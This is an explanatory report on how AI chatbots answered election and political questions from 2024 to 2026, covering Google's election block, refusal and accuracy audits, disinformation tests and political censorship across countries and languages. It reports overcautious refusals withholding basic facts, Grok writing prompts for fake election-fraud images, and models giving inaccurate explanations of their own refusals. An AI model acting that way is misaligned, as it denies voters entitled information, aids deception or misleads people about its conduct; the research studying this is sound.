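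Copilot also blocked practical questions about voting. The US questions in the AI Forensics audit covered how to register, who is eligible, how to vote and how to become a poll worker. Copilot received each of these four questions twice in English. Only four of its 100 English responses about the US election got past the filter, so at least half of the eight responses to these questions must have been blocked.

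Gemini refused, in all five languages, to say which candidates were running for US president or whether voting in European elections is compulsory. Voting is compulsory in five member states. ChatGPT had answered that question incorrectly, so Gemini's refusal was better for voters than ChatGPT's answer. The block on naming the presidential candidates, however, withheld a fact that voters could find on any news site.

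On August 30, 2024, ahead of the US election, Google announced that it would extend the restrictions to AI Overviews (the written summaries above ordinary search results), summaries of YouTube live chats, and images made with Gemini, according to *Don't count on Google's AI products for election info*. Gemini's message still directed people to Google Search, but election questions would now return only ordinary links there.

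Fortune (2024) reported that on election day Gemini responded, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now". OpenAI had no general block on elections, but it also withheld answers that could change within hours. When asked about recent polling that day, ChatGPT's new search feature warned that its information might be out of date and directed the user to news sources such as the Associated Press.

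Google kept its restrictions after the November 2024 US election. In March 2025, Gemini still often refused election questions and would not identify some political figures, although OpenAI and Anthropic had moved towards answering more fully. AIChief's *Google Maintains Strict Limits on Gemini's Political Responses*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, describes Google as the exception among AI companies. In TechCrunch's tests, Gemini had trouble even saying who was president. The election that had prompted the original US policy was over by then, so caution about a coming vote no longer explained the block.

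### Why Gemini refused least in another study

A second large study of the 2024 election appears to contradict the audit. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. In their summary of one set of questions, GPT models refused most often, Claude models less often and Gemini models least often, although Gemini's app was refusing nearly every election question during the same months.

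The researchers wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues, the voting process and the likely result. They asked each one plainly and in 21 other forms, with additions such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", for a total of 12,606 questions. They added 32 questions from standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and medicine to help detect changes in the models unrelated to the election.

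Their analysis of refusals covers only questions that ask which candidate best fits a description, such as "most ethical" or "most divisive". Another model, GPT-4o mini, read each response and gave it five scores between 0 and 1. These showed how far the response pointed to Trump, Harris, Biden, some other answer or no definite answer. The refusal rate is the share of the total score that went to the last two:

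$$R = \frac{s_{\text{other}} + s_{\text{unsure}}}{s_{\text{Trump}} + s_{\text{Harris}} + s_{\text{Biden}} + s_{\text{other}} + s_{\text{unsure}}}$$

If a response scored 0.2 for Trump, 0.2 for Harris, 0.6 for unsure and nothing else, its refusal rate would be 0.6. Cen and colleagues call this measure a proxy. It can count an honest statement that voters disagree, or an answer that names a different politician, as a refusal. The researchers cut responses off after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so a model that took longer than that to answer could also seem to have refused.

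On this measure, the average refusal rate was above 40% for every description. The models refused to call a candidate "weak", "incompetent" or "ethical" more often than "tenacious", "popular" or "divisive". The researchers suspect that safety training caused this difference but could not confirm it.

The ranking by company is less clear than the summary suggests. In the detailed results, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus had the highest rates. Perplexity's model had by far the lowest, and GPT-4o was not far above it, with or without web search. Because OpenAI had models near both ends of the scale, an average for all "GPT models" is a poor estimate of any one model's rate.

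The apparent contradiction over Gemini comes from how Cen and colleagues accessed the models. They reached nine directly through APIs and built the other three by connecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Google Search with their own software. None of the 12 was a consumer chatbot. The researchers had considered testing chatbots, but the apps limited the number of questions and adapted their answers to earlier conversations. Avoiding that would have meant opening new accounts every day.

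AI Forensics had also tested Gemini 1.0 Pro through the API on July 11, 12 days before Cen and colleagues began collecting data, and found no election block there. The block that AI Forensics measured was therefore a filter on the website, which stopped questions regardless of how the model would have answered. Cen and colleagues tested the model without that filter and found it fairly willing to compare candidates.

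OpenAI's pattern was the reverse of Google's. ChatGPT's website had no election filter and answered most questions from voters, while GPT-4, accessed through the API, was among the models most reluctant to judge a candidate's character. Google's app would have been stricter than OpenAI's with a voter asking about a registration deadline, but OpenAI's model could have been stricter than Google's with a programmer asking which candidate was most honest. Neither study supports a general claim that one company was more cautious about elections than the other.

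Even without a filter, the models refused some direct questions but answered indirect ones that amounted to nearly the same thing. Many declined to predict the winner but would estimate how all voters, Trump voters and Harris voters would each answer an exit poll. From these estimates, the researchers could work out which candidate's supporters a model treated as more typical. The results pointed to Harris on some poll questions and to Trump on others, so they were of little use as forecasts.

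The models' behaviour also changed during the campaign. On September 24, 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to estimate how the vote would divide by income. The next day, it still declined but added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic and higher-income voters Republican. Cen and colleagues found lasting shifts on several dates. They traced one in GPT-4o to an OpenAI model update but could not explain others.

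### How Google lifted its block

Google relaxed the block on the Gemini app at some point between March 2025 and June 2026. Bernard found in a quick test that by June 2026, both the app and AI Mode, a chatbot built into Google Search, were answering election questions. Ordinary Google searches on elections still showed no AI-written content, and Bernard took this to mean that the old policy still applied there.

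In September and October 2025, the US non-profit States United collected 216 responses from the AI Overviews in Google Search to voters' questions in six states. It tested the overviews again in early 2026 for *AI and Elections*. In late January, they still gave written answers averaging about 225 words, but on or around February 2, many turned into plain lists of links. Google had therefore lifted its 2024 restriction on AI Overviews, at least for these questions, before withdrawing many of the written answers again.

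Written summaries for election questions came back on some days in mid-February and then disappeared again. In spot checks on days when election questions got only links, questions on other subjects still got written summaries. The lists of links that replaced the summaries had an average of 9.6 sources, compared with 3.7 in the summaries, but no explanation of which to trust.

States United asked Google's AI why Google had made the change. It replied that the change would improve accuracy, address publishers' concerns and make AI search easier to earn money from. This is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a language model has no reliable knowledge of its developer's internal decisions and can produce a plausible explanation for almost any change.

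On September 9, 2026, Google described a more open approach in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026). New tools for the Gemini app, AI Mode and AI Overviews would show polling places, registration deadlines and live results, using data from state and local governments, Democracy Works and the Associated Press. The statement does not mention the earlier block, but it shows that Google now hoped to avoid wrong answers by supplying its systems with official data instead of blocking questions.

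The next day, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as answering more questions about the midterms, although a study had found that nearly a third of their answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

The block was apparently still in force in Brazil, which was to hold a general election in October. Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported, also on September 10, that Google was preventing Gemini from answering questions about elections, candidates and the electoral calendar. The regional news site quoted Google as saying it had adopted the measure globally. This conflicts with Gemini's behavior in the US, and the quotation may repeat the company's explanation from 2024. If the report is right, Google had relaxed its policy country by country as well as product by product.

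Microsoft's later policy is harder to establish. Bernard found no updated election plan from the company for 2026. The last measurement of Copilot's block is the retest by Stanusch and colleagues, in which the block still stopped about three in ten questions.

### AI Mode and the winner of 2020

A week before the 2026 midterms, Google's AI Mode declined to say who had won the 2020 presidential election, though it named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, put the 2020 question to two Google products on October 28. AI Mode pointed to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while the Gemini app named Biden and gave the vote totals.

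Many people suspected a political motive, because Trump has long claimed that the 2020 election was rigged. Google blamed a "technical gap", saying that its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data and answers about older ones against historical records, but that neither check had covered 2020. In a statement quoted in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026), Google said that questions about the 2022 Senate races had the same problem. By the next morning, AI Mode was naming Biden as the winner.

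For *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, Molloy (2026) ran a few dozen queries that Wednesday and got the correct answer by early evening. Molloy guessed that the checking step had failed and that the system was built to send people elsewhere when it could not verify an answer. That would fit Google's account and explain why AI Mode answered questions about the 2024 election, for which it displayed a results card from the Associated Press.

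The technology site Ars Technica got direct answers when it connected through Canada, France, Russia and Taiwan. A Fast Company reporter in Britain also got Biden's name, until she switched to a US connection. Either a check that ran only for American users or a rule that Google had written for them could produce this pattern. Google did not address the difference or answer Molloy's questions.

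## What chatbots told voters before the 2026 US midterms

By the summer of 2026, after Google relaxed its block in the Gemini app, the main chatbots were answering most questions about how to vote. They were more reluctant to say whom to vote for. Most also refused to help mass-produce election falsehoods, but all the image tools that researchers tested made convincing fakes.

*Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Rainey Center survey in which only 9% of respondents said they would use language models to research the midterms. The newsletter Anchor Change describes another poll, of voters who had used or might use AI for political information, in which 44% said they would use it to summarize news or political topics and 43% to check claims. Many more people see AI answers in search engines, where about 60% of US adults say they read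 the AI summaries above the results.

### How to vote

Early in 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts met to test five leading models on 26 voter questions. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none of the models correctly stated that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that researches extremism, ran a much larger test in June 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary ones, such as how to register or whether someone else may return a ballot, and five contained a false or misleading claim. The researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed,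 were in dispute or had caused controversy, so the results probably look worse than a national average would.

The researchers used official sources to write a full reference answer to each ordinary question, then gave each response one of five codes. The best code required an answer to be accurate, current and complete. An answer was incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, be turned away or lose their vote. The other three codes were for outdated rules, other verifiable errors such as an invented deadline, and responses that declined to answer. A language model first compared each response with the reference answer, and seven analysts then coded the responses by hand.

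In English, 71% of the responses to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. The table shows the share of accurate and complete responses for each model. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the drops between English and Spanish that the researchers reported.

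| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63–64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

All six models were the free versions. The researchers asked each question only once, so the small differences in English results among the bottom four could easily be due to chance. The lead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini is too large for chance to explain.

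Very few responses were refusals. De la Fuente and colleagues give no count, but their rounded percentages allow at most about nine refusals among the 900 English responses to ordinary questions, and at most about four among the 300 to questions with a false claim.

The researchers queried five of the models through an API, so these figures would not reflect any blocks in the consumer apps. Analysts typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand because Meta offered no comparable API. Muse Spark's last-place result is therefore not strictly comparable with the others.

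Some errors were simple, such as Muse Spark twice giving Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3, but more often a model gave an outdated rule. Every model, in at least one language, wrongly stated that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled against this in 2025. All the models except Gemini gave an old deadline for Arizona voters to fix a signature that did not match the one on file. They gave it as five business days after the election, but the 2026 limit was five calendar days, so a voter who relied on that answer could have been two days late.

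The models also did better when a question named the rule. Utah asks people who vote by mail for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. Ten of the 12 responses to a direct question about missing digits mentioned the signature check. Across three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine of 36 responses mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained what happens if a voter leaves them out. A voter who doesn't know about the rule is unlikely to ask about it.

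The researchers suggest different causes in different states. In Arizona, no model gave complete and accurate answers more than 70% of the time, and the best was only 23 percentage points ahead of the worst, which suggests that all of them had trouble finding up-to-date information. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was available but some models handled it much better than others.

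Incomplete answers accounted for about 64% of the drop in Spanish. When asked whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the models gave complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Responses that cited no sources were especially poor, probably because the model had not searched the web. Only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

### Why other studies found different error rates

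In its first round of tests, in autumn 2025, States United found at least one verifiable error in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google AI's. It found no errors in the second round, in January and February 2026. Both products may well have improved, but the two rounds are not directly comparable because the first covered three basic questions about registration and election dates in six states, while the second covered more subjects in only three states.

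Google's switch from written summaries to links also made a score of zero easier to reach, because a list of links contains no factual claims that could be wrong. All 79 responses in one of the study's three test conditions, and some in another, contained only such a list. ChatGPT wrote full answers throughout, so its score is better evidence of improvement.

Many accurate answers were incomplete. When researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time, and Google's written summaries did so 44.4% of the time. Many of these omissions were in answers about Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates and was still accepting more.

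Both organizations tested Pennsylvania, Michigan and Arizona, but ISD asked harder questions. States United asked when the primary was and how to vote by mail. It did not ask what happens to a Pennsylvania ballot with a missing date, and ISD found every model out of date on questions like this. ISD also scored omissions and errors on the same scale, so the 29% of English answers it found flawed include many that States United would have counted as accurate.

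A third study found a much higher error rate. Forum AI, which has experts grade chatbots' responses, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. A factually correct answer could still fail if, for instance, the graders thought it leaned towards one party.

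Forum AI's questions covered a wide range of news topics, so its election results are weak evidence of whether a chatbot can give the right registration deadline. A long answer about a political dispute also contains more factual claims than an answer about a date, so it is more likely to include at least one mistake. The best comparison with the 36% is ISD's 12% of outdated or inaccurate answers, not its 29%.

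The Forum AI and ISD studies agree on which systems were most accurate. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives Forum AI's accuracy scores as 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. ISD also found OpenAI's and Google's models well ahead of Anthropic's and xAI's. The studies used different questions and graders, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the gap was real in the first half of 2026.

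### Official links and data in place of a block

In 2024, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, urged AI companies to have their chatbots direct users to authoritative sources of election information. A chatbot can do this and still answer the question, so the voter gets an explanation and a way to check it.

In States United's second round, ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its responses, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. For questions about the nearest polling place, the rates were 88.2% for ChatGPT and 100% for Google, because neither could look up a voter's address and both had to send the person to an official tool. They often left the website out when they could answer a question themselves.

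After Google replaced its summaries with links, results in ordinary private-browsing sessions still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites. States United put Google's referral rate at zero, which overstates the loss.

When someone asks Claude about an election, Anthropic's app shows a banner, separate from the model's answer, that links to TurboVote, a voter information service run by Democracy Works. The banner appears whether or not the model recommends a source, and it remains useful if the answer is wrong. States United recommended that other companies copy it. Chatbots that other companies build on Claude through the API may not have the banner.

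OpenAI and Google also use Democracy Works' information, and Google adds live results from the Associated Press. With current data like this, a chatbot doesn't have to rely on its training or on whatever page a web search returns. This should help most with recently changed rules, which caused many of the errors in ISD's test.

There is little independent evidence yet of how much these arrangements improved the answers. De la Fuente and colleagues say their June results may not fully reflect OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships. They also criticize the companies for focusing on major national elections, because voters in primaries, local contests and off-year elections need accurate deadlines too.

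Citing a higher share of official sources did not by itself make a model more accurate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but government sites supplied 95% of GPT-5.5's citations for ordinary questions and only 38% of Gemini's. Official pages can be out of date, and the researchers advise election offices to remove old deadlines and documents that a chatbot might find.

Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that many of the broken links in chatbots' answers led to pages of the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Trump administration had taken down a lot of these pages. Norden did not know what chatbots should do if a formerly trusted agency started to publish false information. A policy of always citing official sources does not resolve this problem.

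### Whom to vote for

A few weeks before July 2026, Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude initially declined, so Taylor, who describes herself as a liberal Democrat, made her request more specific. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are all trained to avoid political questions that could expose biases, according to a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

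Once a voter has described her politics, a chatbot can tell her which candidate comes closest to her views without saying which is best. This is less neutral than it may seem, because the model still has to decide what each candidate stands for and which of the voter's views matter most. For a local contest with little news coverage, it may have to rely mostly on a campaign website.

Cen and colleagues saw models answer indirect questions in much the same way in 2024. A test of only direct questions would therefore overstate how strictly a chatbot avoids giving voting advice.

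The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that some chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Grok appears to have been the least reluctant to recommend candidates, judging by the San Francisco Standard report that Bernard cited. These reports show that chatbots didn't always refuse, but they don't establish how often each one recommended a candidate.

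Two voters may also get different advice from the same chatbot. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who study how chatbots answer voters, told The New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. They were still developing ways to analyse their data. But Berinsky thought it was clear that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

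Few people ask for such advice yet, at least in Britain. In a survey there cited by CSIS, 4.5% of respondents said they had used chatbots to help decide how to vote, and 14.1% said they would be open to it. Even a small share of voters could matter in a close local race if a chatbot consistently favoured one candidate.

### Agreeing with election falsehoods

A chatbot can spread a falsehood by agreeing with a user who already believes it, but this was rare in ISD's test. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%, respectively. Most of the rest took no clear position. Gemini did this in 18% of its English responses and Muse Spark in 22%, compared with no more than 4% for any other model.

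A language model coded the chatbots' answers for this part of the test. Analysts checked 5% of its decisions and judged between 92% and 100% of them correct. The coding rules were strict. When asked how many noncitizens vote undetected in Ohio, GPT-5.5 roughly estimated 0 to 20 in a typical major election and added that the number was not in the hundreds or thousands. This was coded as endorsing the false claim, on the grounds that nobody can count undetected votes. Many readers would see it as an unsupported guess in an answer that mostly rejected the claim.

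The models had more trouble with claims that were partly true or hard to disprove. Five of the six failed to refute the claim in a question about "ballot harvesting", or collecting other people's ballots, in North Carolina. The state had a case of illegal ballot collection in 2018, so a flat denial would have been wrong.

The Brennan Center reached a similar result with six chatbots in a study that ran from February to August 2026. Its researchers took false claims from the social media feeds of people who deny election results, presented them to the chatbots and kept pressing. None of the chatbots endorsed the claims. Norden told Hendrix that this surprised him, because chatbots tend to end up agreeing with users who push them.

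Half of the responses nevertheless contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three contained a factual error. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) includes an example from a researcher on the study. Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. The mistake did not change the conclusion, but a suspicious reader who noticed it might have trusted the rest of the answer less.

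Both studies used claims that journalists and officials had already debunked many times. New falsehoods are harder for chatbots to catch, because a chatbot that searches the web may find the false story before a correction. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods.

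### Producing election falsehoods

Earlier models were much more willing to write election disinformation. In 2024, researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute published DisElect, a set of 2,200 requests for help with election disinformation and 50 harmless requests about elections. Most of the 13 models they tested broadly complied with the harmful requests. The few that refused them also refused some harmless ones, so these models seem to have reacted partly to the subject of elections.

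For its 2026 study, the Brennan Center asked chatbots to write 100 prompts that would make image and video tools produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused at this point, saying they could not help spread deceptive material, but they had already given advice on how to make such content convincing.

Grok wrote all 100 prompts. It warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest, but also replied, "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Norden thought Grok was referring to its system prompt, which xAI had published and which listed forbidden activities such as helping to build a nuclear bomb. In a later run, Grok wrote the prompts without giving this explanation. If Norden is right, Grok differed from the other chatbots at least partly because of which activities xAI had chosen to list.

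Every image, video and audio tool in the study produced some convincing fakes. They included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive. Norden was surprised that the tools sometimes added official seals and real officials without being asked, which made the fakes more believable.

Some tools made most of the requested scene but left out the detail that suggested fraud, or offered to label a document as fictional. Ahmed considers these partial answers weak because people can easily undo them, and argues that an outright refusal may sometimes be better, since a nearly finished fake image already contains most of what a propagandist needs.

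The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October. Of the six image generators, only OpenAI's showed real improvement, according to Ahmed and Doyle (2026) in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*. In the spring, a slower version of ChatGPT had been stricter about a fake government memo than a faster one, and both had sometimes made realistic fakes. By October, ChatGPT consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, and OpenAI had closed the gap between the two versions.

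Two other companies had become more permissive. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

Most chatbots also answered wrongly when the researchers asked whether these fake images were authentic, even when the chatbot had made the image itself. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, requires companies to attach information about an image's origin and offer free detection tools, but the chatbots still failed a follow-up test. Norden pointed out that the law does not require companies to make their marks readable by other companies' tools.

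Refusals also don't stop propagandists whose requests look ordinary. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write news stories under the journalists' names. The operatives tried to place almost 100 of these stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them. A request for a news article gives a chatbot little reason to refuse, so a company has to detect such a campaign from how an account behaves over time.

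## Political refusals that change with country and language

In 2024, Copilot's election filter blocked far more questions in English than in German, and in 2026 chatbots gave US voters poorer answers in Spanish than in English. Similar differences appear in answers about politics in general. What a chatbot will write about a government depends partly on where its developer is based, which government the user asks about and in what language. There is less evidence that the user's location matters, except that some companies don't serve some countries.

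### Chinese models on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models the full set in 100 separate conversations, in random order. They counted a response as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

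When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none.

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, some of them false. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models and about 8% for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

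A model might respond like this because of what it learned, not because its developer restricted it. Decades of censorship have removed much material about protests and dissidents from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on that text may know little about them. To test this, Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English, where the training text is less censored. The models generally refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models.

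The researchers looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that people in China can discuss in public, such as regulations and top leaders. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with the American models shrank. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, or tuned for customers who prefer cautious answers, they should have refused these questions about as often as the rest.

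The result is weaker evidence against the training-data explanation, because the most heavily censored subjects are also the ones with the least Chinese text. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases included "I do not know", so real ignorance would also count as a refusal. The English test deals with this problem better. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

### What Chinese rules require

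China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. According to Pan and Xu, the measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. Before a company releases a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, it must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC, China's internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

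The CAC also checks compliance after release. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the companies 360 and DeepInsight Technology had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one based on a version released before the rules took effect. That fits the idea that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its lower refusal rate equally well.

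A company can comply with government rules without having its chatbot refuse a question. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model answered that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

Comparing two copies of DeepSeek V3 helps show where its restrictions are applied. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues ran one copy on their own servers and reached the other through DeepSeek's API. They counted a response as moderated if the model refused, evaded the question, buried the answer in warnings, left out sensitive details or gave false information. On statements about religion in China, they found moderation in 41% of the API's responses, about 24% of the downloaded copy's and 1.7% of GPT-4o mini's.

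DeepSeek therefore seems to add some restrictions on its own servers, but many are part of the model itself. A company outside China that downloads the model and builds a product on it also gets the built-in restrictions, perhaps without knowing it.

### Criticizing governments at home and abroad

American models can also treat governments differently. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust.

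The researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticizing the authorities. They also asked three yes-or-no questions: whether the authorities had done a good job, whether to support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. Finally, they asked for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting it. The targets in each of ten countries were a high office, a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. The researchers made every request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 responses.

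The Board classed Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive because their laws punish criticism of the authorities and the state actively enforces them. It classed Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US as permissive because they have no such laws or rarely enforce them. It checked enforcement against ratings from the non-profit Freedom House.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence.

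The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the Board gives for eight of the ten. (The Board shortens some names, for example calling Claude Sonnet 4.5 "Claude Sonnet 4".)

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
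| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

One Google model had a large gap and another refused nothing, so neither the company's location nor a single company-wide policy can explain the pattern.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. It made none about Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it declined a flyer about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, it wrote that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", which the Trump and King Charles flyers contradict. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable.

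Speech laws don't fully predict the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every requested flyer about Erdogan, even though Turkey punishes insults to its leaders. Both refused nearly all flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and Gemini's reasoning often mentioned laws against insulting the monarch. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive countries. China's claim to Taiwan may lead models to treat the subject as sensitive.

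The Board considered several possible causes: bias in the training data, side effects of later training, and deliberate choices by companies worried about legal risk or government pressure. It could not distinguish between them using the responses alone. The Associated Press asked several of the companies about the study but got no immediate reply, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

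Concern for the user's safety could also explain some refusals. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. The flyer request stated that there was a protest in the country concerned, and someone who handed out such a flyer in Bangkok or Riyadh could go to prison. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive countries.

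The Board argues that the refusals could stop people in Brisbane from protesting against China or Saudi Arabia. Its test doesn't quite show this, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the user was in Australia. The model might have been more willing to write a flyer for a protest in Brisbane. The limericks are stronger evidence for the Board's concern, because Claude and other models refused to write some of them even though the request didn't mention a protest.

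The models' answers to yes-or-no questions showed a different kind of bias. DeepSeek V3.2 gave 60 clear answers about China's leaders and institutions, all favourable. DeepSeek R1 was favourable in 84% of its answers about China but only 2% of those about Turkey. Neither model refused many of these questions, so comparing refusal rates would not have revealed this bias.

### The user's location

For their wider study, Lipphardt and colleagues wrote 1,118 statements and questions on sensitive subjects, translated them into 13 languages and collected more than 700,000 responses from 15 models. They queried DeepSeek's API and the models that run only on company servers through connections in 12 countries. Political content was moderated less than most other kinds, at about 17% on average compared with 53% for hate speech, but its moderation rate varied most from place to place.

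Connections in Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but the comparison is misleading because the same models weren't available everywhere. Only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok were available in Russia, so its average left out OpenAI's models, one of which had the lowest moderation rate in the study. Russia's average would therefore probably have been high even if every model had ignored location. Its moderation rate for political content was below average.

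Results for a single model are more informative. Lipphardt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its responses to German political statements when the connection was in India, about 35% in Germany and about 29% in Brazil. Chance may account for part of this difference, because the researchers put each statement to a model only once per language and location. They also drew up to half of the statements at random, so the set may not have been identical in every country.

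In Cuba and Iran, access was a bigger obstacle than refusals. Of the eight models that the researchers reached through company APIs, only DeepSeek was available there. Users who could not get around these restrictions would have had only this Chinese model to ask, apart from any they could download and run themselves.

### The user's language

The language of a question had clearer effects. Across all subjects, Lipphardt and colleagues found moderation in 34% of responses to Zulu prompts, 28% for German and 22% for Portuguese. They suspect the models were trained on little Zulu text and so responded more cautiously. That explanation is less convincing for refusals in a widely used language such as Russian.

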